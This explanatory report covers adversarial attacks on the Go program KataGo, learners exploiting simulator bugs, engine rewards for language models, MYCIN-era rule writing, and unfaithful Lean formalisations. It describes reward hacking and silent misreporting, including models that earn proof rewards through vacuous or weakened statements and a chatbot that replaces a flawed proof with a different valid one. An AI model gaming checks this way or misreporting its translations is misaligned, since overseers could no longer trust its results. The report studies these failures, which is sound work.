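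One weakness came from the training targets. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns. Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to 100%, which discarded the difference between, say, mate in three and mate in five. In completely winning positions, the student sometimes switched aimlessly between plans and drew or even lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by consulting Stockfish whenever the student's top five moves all scored above 99%.

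Leela Chess Zero learned from the results of games against itself, without Stockfish. Its network beat the student even without search, although the two differ in too many ways to credit the training method alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by choosing moves directly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network finding the only drawing move in a fortress, a position where the weaker side can't make progress but can hold off the stronger side. Search-based chess engines have often misjudged fortresses, and a student trained to copy their scores would tend to learn the same mistakes.

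### Is a superhuman engine a safe judge?

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, also learned mostly by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores the moves that could follow. With a modest amount of search, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to predict its replies. The first attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo played without search. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into ending the game early by passing. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove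 them, but under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, the stones stopped the territory from counting. A simple rule against passing too soon stopped this attack completely.

The second attack was much harder to stop. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million, a search that can take more than an hour. Yet the attacker plays so poorly overall that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

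For anyone using an engine as a judge, KataGo's estimates during these games are more worrying than its losses. It typically put its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture. If a developer rewarded a learner for reaching positions that KataGo rated highly, the learner could receive nearly the full reward for a lost position. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in the roughly three years that Go players had been using KataGo. As with the faulty checkers described earlier, ordinary use revealed little about what a determined search would find.

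### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other was a new Go program built with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's architecture caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three defences, as the results below show. The figure of 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024).

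| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

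Each row involves a different attacker except for the two from December 2023, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. The defences did make attacks harder. A fresh attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% when the defender searched much more, after training with about a quarter of the defender's computation.

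Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players saw little difference between them. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which a beginner can pick up from an explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more promising result from a network that mixes transformer layers with the older kind. On 24 games from the original attack, it reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But these games were fixed, and they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go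 AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, also includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

None of this means that people have caught up with KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone head start. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, puts Shin's chance of winning the deciding game at 99% before the first move, and describes the game as a calm contest for territory, unlike the ring attack. KataGo took a game from Shin despite the handicap, but it can still lose to an amateurish trick.

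### Exploiting the simulator

Learners have exploited flaws in simulated physics for decades. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that could walk and swim, and warned that the creatures would find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. A few years later Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. Some got excellent scores by applying a force that would probably have killed a real pilot, because the number was so large that it overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

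OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment of 2019 produced similar tricks. The simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls. Hiders learned to force ramps out of the arena. Both strategies were legitimate under the reward, because the simulator, including its faults, was the only environment the players had.

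Developers often use domain randomisation to make simulated training work on real machines. They vary friction, weight, size and other properties between simulations, so that a strategy that depends on one exact setting fails in the others. OpenAI used this in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary solving program chose which faces to turn, and the network learned only how to move the fingers. The real hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest, which needed 26. The solver's instructions were exact, so the failures came from the physical part of the task.

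Four years later, researchers at the University of Zurich did better with Swift, a racing drone. They trained it in a simulator corrected with data from real flights, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The transfer to real flight was impressive, but Swift knew the track and raced in conditions like those in training. Randomisation can't prepare a system for an effect that every version of the simulator leaves out. Real flights do at least provide an independent test, since a drone that relies on a simulator's bug will fail in them.

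### Better moves or better reasoning?

Language models can now learn from engines too. *ChessArena* (2025) gives a model's answer three rewards, each 1 or 0, and adds them up with weights:

$$R = \epsilon_f r_f + \epsilon_l r_l + \epsilon_t r_t$$

A chess model can be trained with three rewards, one for using the right format, one for making a legal move and one for matching one of Stockfish's top moves. The last reward treats a move that only just missed the list the same as a blunder that loses the queen. *Xiangqi-R1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese chess that learned from expert comments and engine evaluations, then from reinforcement learning with several rewards.

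*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used a chess network to give language models graded rewards for the quality of each move. These often worked better than all-or-nothing rewards, but the language models levelled off far below expert strength. The study attributes this to the underlying models' limited understanding of chess, which reinforcement learning could not make up for.

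Engine rewards can improve a model's moves, but there is much less evidence that they teach it to reason about the game. Under *ChessArena*'s formula, a model gets full marks for a top move even if its explanation describes a nonexistent threat, and loses the third reward if a sensible analysis ends in the wrong move. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns that choosing a strong move isn't necessarily evidence of strategic planning. A better test would be to move one piece so that the model's stated reason no longer applies, and see whether its choice changes.

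A model can still learn something general without explaining it well. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a network on Stockfish 17's judgements and tested it on positions unlike those in its training. As the title suggests, the network could combine what it had learned in new ways, which is evidence against pure memorisation. It doesn't show that a language model's written reasoning produces its moves.

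Even a student that always agreed with Stockfish would have shown only that it was good at winning, which is what Stockfish is built to do. A chess coach may instead want a sound move that a beginner can understand. Maia, a network that Ruoss and colleagues cite, learned from 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels. It would score badly on agreement with Stockfish, but it predicts a club player's next move better than Stockfish does.

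The rules of chess define what counts as winning, but for an engine that plans delivery drone routes, someone has to decide how much noise over people's homes matters compared with speed. If the engine's score leaves out noise, a student model that matches it perfectly will choose the same noisy routes, and comparing the two won't reveal the problem.

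## Why was it so hard to get experts' knowledge into rules?

Expert systems relied on human judgements, like the one about drone noise, for almost everything they did, and their builders tried to get these judgements from specialists one rule at a time. The programs that applied the rules were fairly simple. Getting the rules was the slow part, and later tools only partly sped it up.

### From the specialist to the rule base

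The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford in the mid-1960s. It worked out the structure of an organic molecule from the fragments that a mass spectrometer broke it into. At first its programmers wrote the chemistry directly into the code. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the Stanford projects, a function called WEIGHT contained the atomic weight of carbon, and someone had to rewrite it whenever a test case involved an element it lacked. The team moved such facts into tables and later put much of the chemistry into rules. This made changes easy, but a programmer still had to learn enough chemistry to ask a chemist useful questions.

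MYCIN, the medical system from the first section, recommended antibiotics based on a doctor's answers to its questions about a patient's infection. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how the work began. Stanley Cohen, Stanford's head of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician, supplied the medical knowledge. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote the program with advice from the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. The doctors stated rules at each meeting, and they could soon see the effects of those rules in Shortliffe's prototype.

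This grew into a regular cycle. The expert proposed a rule, and a knowledge engineer entered it and reran old cases to see whether it had broken anything. The expert then tried new cases until the system got one wrong, and the cycle began again. MYCIN had 200 rules by 1975, about three years after the project began, and eventually about 500. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes nearly a decade of work on MYCIN and related programs.

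John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began XCON in late 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation, which built computers to order. The program checked that an order included the necessary cables, cabinets and power supplies, and worked out where each part went. McDermott learned the task from Digital's manuals and its configuration specialists. The specialists could easily describe the usual steps, but they recalled many exceptions only when they saw the program get a configuration wrong. XCON had about 250 rules after a few months and about 750 by the end of 1979. It later grew to thousands of rules, which needed constant upkeep.

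### A rule in use

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical MYCIN rule, Rule 36, in both code and English. If an organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't hold a standard purple dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is *Bacteroides*, a kind of bacterium common in the gut. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

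*Knowledge Engineering* shows someone entering a similar rule, Rule 200, in the 1974 version. It has the same three conditions, plus two more requiring that the organism came from the blood and that it entered the body through the gut. The rule writer typed these in English and entered 9 at MYCIN's prompt for a certainty from 1 to 10. MYCIN then printed its own version of the rule, with a certainty factor of 0.9, for the writer to approve.

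Suppose both rules are in the system and a doctor wants to identify an organism from a patient's blood. MYCIN works backwards from that question. It collects all the rules that draw conclusions about the organism's identity and checks their conditions, using other rules where it can and asking the doctor where it can't. If the laboratory is certain that the organism is a Gram-negative, anaerobic rod, Rule 36 gives *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.6.

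The doctor suspects that the infection entered through the gut, but rates this at only 6 out of 10. MYCIN treats a set of conditions as only as certain as the weakest one, so Rule 200 contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the formula for combining two positive certainty factors, $X$ and $Y$:

$$X + Y(1-X) = 0.6 + 0.54 \times 0.4 = 0.816$$

The second rule removes 54% of the doubt that the first one left. But 0.816 is probably too high, because Rule 200 repeats all of Rule 36's conditions, so the same laboratory results count twice. EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN for building other expert systems, later warned rule writers about such overlaps.

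MYCIN then chooses drugs for all the organisms that remain likely. In van Melle's sample consultation, four remained, and one antibiotic, gentamicin, covered them all.

### What did the numbers mean?

A certainty factor could reflect how strongly a finding pointed to an organism, how dangerous it would be to miss that organism, or how much the rule's author trusted the rule. For example, MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A reader couldn't tell how much of the number came from probability and how much from caution.

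In February 1976 the MYCIN team argued by e-mail about the certainty factors in Victor Yu's new rules for meningitis. MYCIN ignored conclusions with a certainty of 0.2 or less, but Yu gave many minor clues factors lower than that so that several together could pass the threshold. Two clues at 0.15, for instance, combine to about 0.28. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that some combinations might make no medical sense. A doctor who saw all the clues together might instead ask why the patient had been given a certain drug.

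Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without disrupting Yu's system. She also passed on a warning from Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, that even if Stanford's experts agreed on the right numbers, experts on the East Coast probably wouldn't.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. Rounding to 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 changed the list of suspected organisms in five cases, but changed the treatment in only one. Rounding to 0, ½ or 1 changed the treatment in three. Experts could therefore disagree quite widely about the numbers without much effect on these patients' treatment, probably because one drug often works against several organisms.

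*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend belief networks, which use ordinary probability theory and can represent clues that depend on each other, though somebody still has to decide which clues depend on which.

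### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum made "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" the standard name for the difficulty of getting expertise into programs. Part of the problem was that experts often can't explain what they do. Clancey ran into this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In his 1983 analysis, which reappears as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they had consciously taken. Clancey thinks experts skip the steps that stay the same from one patient to the next.

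The rules left these steps out too. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact was in the system. A doctor who knows the reason might accept stained teeth if no other drug could save the child, but a program with only the rule can't weigh the harm against the benefit. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule for using two antibiotics together that omitted the reason, that each makes the other more effective.

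Other knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. But nothing in the system recorded the connection between the two conditions. MYCIN tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, which often had no medical reason behind it. If a doctor asked why MYCIN needed a piece of information, it could only show the rule it was trying to apply.

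Clancey found that adding the missing reasons wasn't always practical. Doctors can't check every step in the process that leads to an infection. They often work out how a bacterium entered the body only after they have identified it, so a program that had to establish the route of entry first could get stuck.

Extra detail can also make a rule less useful. Clancey (1993) discusses the advice to ask a general question before a specific one in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. An engineer could spell out when this helps, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need information on how rare every finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop applying the advice in other situations where the advice would have helped.

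The form of the rules could also distort what the expert meant. MYCIN didn't allow "or" as the main connective in a rule's conditions, so engineers usually wrote a separate rule for each alternative. Suppose a doctor would give a diagnosis a certainty of 0.4 if a patient had any of three symptoms. With three separate rules, the certainty for a patient with all three symptoms becomes $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$, but the doctor may have meant 0.4 no matter how many symptoms were present. The team knew about this problem but never fixed it, because it never caused enough trouble.

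Working with the system also changed how experts thought. Van Melle reports that MYCIN's backward reasoning confused many of them at first, but they soon learned to organise their knowledge to suit it. Some felt that writing rules had made their decisions more consistent. These changes may have been a real benefit, but they make it hard to tell how much of the resulting knowledge the experts had beforehand.

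By 1993 Clancey had concluded that the engineers invented concepts and causal models as well as recording them. In the older view of their job, he wrote, they were like priests who receive the word from above and pass it down unchanged. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

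### Better ways to ask

Experts find it easier to spot a mistake in a particular case than to list everything they know. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS around this observation in the 1970s. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, the expert could use TEIRESIAS to trace the rules behind it, find one that was wrong or missing, and type a correction in English. A new rule had to apply to the case at hand, which helped both the expert and the program work out what it should contain. TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with a model of similar rules. If most rules about an organism's identity mentioned the site of infection and the new one didn't, TEIRESIAS could suggest adding it.

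The team considered TEIRESIAS a successful experiment, and much of it went into EMYCIN. But the infectious-disease specialists who worked on MYCIN never used the full program routinely. A correction for one patient could cause mistakes with others, so someone still had to rerun the old cases. *Knowledge Engineering* concludes that the team had underestimated how much work it took to build a good set of rules and how much an expert needed to understand about the whole system.

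In protocol analysis, a method from psychology, the expert thinks aloud while solving a real problem instead of being asked for rules. The engineer records the session and works out what information the expert used and in what order. This captures details that people forget or tidy up in an interview. But it is slow, and experts say little about steps they take automatically, which are often the ones the engineer most needs.

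The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955, draws out the distinctions an expert makes. The interviewer names three items and asks how two are alike and different from the third. Given bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, for example, a doctor might say that the first develops quickly and the other two slowly. The doctor then rates other diseases on the same scale, and software looks for patterns that could become rules. John Boose used the method at Boeing in the 1980s to build prototype expert systems, often in about two hours. The method works best for choosing among known alternatives and helps much less with a task like XCON's, where the program has to assemble an answer from parts.

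Learning rules from examples reduced the need for interviews. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, counts Michalski and Chilausky's 1980 work on plant diseases among the breakthroughs. Their program learned rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 290 cases. On 340 new cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right about 98% of the time, compared with about 72% for rules based on what a plant pathologist had told the researchers. But people still chose which features of a plant to record, and they labelled the cases. If experts used a feature that nobody had recorded, the program couldn't learn to use it.

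Boose and Gaines founded a series of workshops on knowledge acquisition in 1986. They had planned for about 40 specialists, but more than 400 people asked to attend. By 2000 the series and its offshoots had held 30 meetings and produced over 1,000 papers. Gaines judges that some techniques worked well, including ripple-down rules, in which an expert corrects a mistake by attaching an exception to the rule that caused it. Each correction applies only where the old rule would have fired, so it is less likely to cause trouble elsewhere. But he also concludes that the large-scale transfer of expertise that had excited industry in the 1980s never happened.

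### Do experts follow rules at all?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought the project rested on a mistake about expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they argue that beginners follow rules and experts mostly don't. A new driver changes gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver does it by the sound and feel of the car. They also argue that experts, when asked for their rules, fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, and that a program built from these will never be better than competent.

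To support this, the brothers had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He probably wasn't consciously applying rules, although he might have been doing so unconsciously.

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had already put a similar challenge to the MYCIN team, asking whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. They said they were doing neither. They wanted a program that made decisions as good as an expert's and that doctors could understand, and this didn't require a theory of expertise.

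Gaines gives an example that suggests a program can match experts without copying them. It is a system at a fermentation plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. Within a few weeks, its expert, Phil, was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions as he did, and it saved him 40 hours of work a month. But it still paged him or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

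The soybean results partly support both sides. The pathologist's own rules were much worse than those the program learned, which is what the Dreyfus brothers would expect if experts can't put their skill into words. But the program also used explicit rules to make its successful diagnoses. The brothers were probably right that experts can't simply write down their skill as a list of rules, but such a list might still be able to perform the same task.

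### Writing rules for good conduct

People who write formal criteria for an AI system's conduct should expect much the same difficulties. Criteria for ordinary cases will probably be quick to write, especially now that language models can draft them, but the exceptions will take much longer. For example, a rule might forbid an assistant to reveal one person's medical details to another. Its author may not think of a paramedic asking about an unconscious patient's allergies until the assistant refuses to answer. Reviewers therefore need to see the criteria applied to many cases, including strange ones. They should also record the reason for each rule, which helps people recognise exceptions even if the checker can't.

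Some criteria should be easier to write than medical rules. Gaines points out that expert systems did well where an authority had already laid down the rules, as with government codes and operating procedures. A company can likewise decide that its AI agent must not delete a customer's files without permission. But Gaines warns that such rules are rarely complete, and people usually need to add guidance from practice. The company's rule, for instance, doesn't make clear whether permission to "clean up" a folder covers deleting the only copy of a report.

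Disagreement about weights may also do more harm than it did in MYCIN, where rounding the certainty factors rarely changed the treatment because one drug often covered several organisms. If developers use a score for conduct as a reward, giving politeness slightly too much weight relative to honesty could train a model to flatter.

Disputes about mistakes will also be harder to settle. A laboratory could often identify the organism eventually, and Digital's technicians could find out whether a computer's parts fitted together. If two reviewers disagree about whether an assistant was too blunt with a grieving user, they can ask more people, but those people may disagree for the same reasons.

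## Does a formal specification say what people meant?

Reviewers may disagree about whether an assistant was too blunt, but mathematicians agree about what Fermat's Last Theorem means. It says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. It is still easy to get wrong in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, gives this version:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

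Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean reports no error, because a false statement can still be well-formed. Someone would notice this mistake fairly soon, since nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

### Vacuous theorems

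Many theorems have the form "for every $x$, if $H(x)$ then $C(x)$". If no $x$ satisfies the assumption $H$, the theorem is true whatever $C$ is, because there are no cases to check. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, in which language models had to translate the deliberately wrong step "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$" into Lean. (The correct value is 45, since $3^{x+2} = 9 \cdot 3^x$.) One model, Kimina, declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became provable. Every specialised translation model tested made silent changes like this, and the ones that were best at translating correct statements made them most often. They had probably learned to treat whatever they translate as true.

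The kernel is working correctly here. A proof from contradictory assumptions is valid, and a model that earns a reward for one has met the checker's requirements.

### An audit of five benchmarks

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mistakes in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to compare theorem-proving models. Counting copies and revised editions, the collections had 13 versions with about 10,000 problems.

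They wrote programs that look for risky patterns. Division is one, because Lean defines $2/0$ as 0. Subtraction is another, because $2 - 3$ is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. When a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and reports the division only if it can't find a proof. Other programs search for numbers that disprove the statement, for contradictory assumptions, and for axioms that a solver could cite instead of finding a proof.

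This produced 4,833 findings, but most were only warnings, and the same fault could appear in several versions of a benchmark. The programs mechanically confirmed 398 of the findings as serious faults. Half of these were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and another 79 were statements with counterexamples.

Other faults are harder for a program to spot. Some translations left out half the question, such as the part asking when two quantities are equal. The translation of one CombiBench problem required a number to be the smallest period of a sequence, but also barred it from being a trivial period, presumably zero, which every sequence has. No number could meet both conditions, so the theorem was vacuous. A ProverBench problem was wrong before anyone translated it, because its source had swapped two variables in the solution of an equation.

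Language models helped find these faults but raised many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

The faults can push scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues manually repaired 20 problems with confirmed faults. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, which were impossible, but one solved three of the repaired versions and the other solved two. However, scores fell when the models were tested on a corrected edition of ProofNet, because some of the original statements were weaker than the problems they came from. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the problems are sound.

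A capable prover can also expose a bad translation by finding a suspiciously easy proof. An AI system called Aristotle resolved number 124 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then.

### Statements too long to read

Olympiad problems are usually short enough for a person to compare with their translations, but research mathematics often isn't. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard examined what the accompanying Lean code established. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard thinks it published before some of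 the translations were finished. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code stated the conjecture.

Even when the right theorem is there, checking it may require reading a lot of code. A statement depends on the definitions of its terms, and Mathlib, the library that human experts have vetted, lacks many of those definitions. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions in the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

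He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence because, if the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, and a proof that it was complete would fail. But this argument works only for mistakes that make the theorem false. If the definition of a simple group wrongly excluded some groups, the theorem would be easier to prove.

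### The Navier–Stokes disputes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that they can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the flow becomes infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether this can happen, and the announcement led to two separate arguments about meaning.

The first was about the question itself. OpenAI's proof applies a carefully designed external force to the fluid. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows this, but most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no such force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that the blow-up disappears when the force is removed, so OpenAI's method can't settle the case that interested most people. The English text already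 differed from what people wanted, 26 years before anyone translated it into Lean.

The second argument is about the proof. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the code and found that they didn't match.

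They begin with a simpler case. The polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, based on the false factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

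In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the size of a function and its first $m$ derivatives after a certain operation. The bound uses the derivatives of the original function $F$ up to order $m+4$:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest theorem in the Lean code is slightly weaker because it requires derivatives up to order $m+5$. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink faster than necessary, so it needs an extra derivative. The Lean code also has a different bound on the effect of pressure and proves it with a different argument.

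Bastounis and colleagues accept that the formal theorem is true and don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. The functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, so needing one more apparently didn't affect the final result. But they argue that Lean checked a different proof from the one in the paper, so people still have to review the paper in the usual way. The difference matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma, or to a developer who trains a model on the paper because "Lean has checked it", but not to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up.

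### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook gives a numbered list of polynomials and picks one, $p_e$. It defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which the equation $p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

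The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. If every $n$ gives an equation with a solution, there is no such number. Bastounis and colleagues hold that in that case a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. To do this reliably, the translator would have to work out whether $n_e$ exists.

Here they use a well-known theorem that connects polynomial equations with computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial such that the equation for $n$ has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input $n$. Nine unknowns are enough. For these polynomials,

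$$n_e \text{ exists} \iff \text{the program runs forever on at least one input}$$

No algorithm can decide this for every program. The problem is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on a given input. Even an algorithm that could look up the answer to every halting question could not solve it. More elaborate definitions of $n_e$ make the problem harder still, without limit.

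Trying translations until Lean accepts one may not solve this, because Lean can accept a bad one. For example, the equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ doesn't exist. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore makes $n_e$ equal to 0 and $r_e$ equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

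The theorem is correct, but it has less bearing on practice than the paper suggests. It rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, but a translator could still sometimes answer "I don't know", or add "provided that $n_e$ exists" and leave that condition for someone to prove. Human mathematicians can't decide every such case either. Undecidability also didn't cause the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code, which more likely arose because any valid proof of the final theorem counted as success, whether or not it followed the paper.

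Translation also goes wrong with much more ordinary material. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. It had mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon checked the translations themselves. Jack McCarthy examined one book, for which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the system had apparently succeeded only with results already in Mathlib.

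### A correct program with two bugs

Software specifications have the same problem, and they also have to fit a program that runs on a real machine. A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main ones covers any data $x$ smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x)) = x$$

This is a sensible property, but two programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Other theorems about lean-zip therefore cover the compression format itself.

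kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. It ran the program more than 105 million times on strange inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, which is an excellent result for software of this kind.

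It did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. This code used the sizes listed in the archive's directory without checking them, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which the kernel also depends on. When a program requested a block of memory of nearly $2^{64}$ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, the total overflowed, and the runtime set aside only about 23 bytes. The program could then write far beyond the end of the block.

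Both bugs lay outside what the theorems covered, for different reasons. Nobody had specified the property that the archive reader lacked, though it was easy to state. For example, the specification could have required that the reader never request more memory than the size of the file justifies. No theorem about lean-zip's own code could have ruled out the runtime bug, because the proofs relied on the runtime being correct. The missing size check would still have kept that file from triggering the bug.

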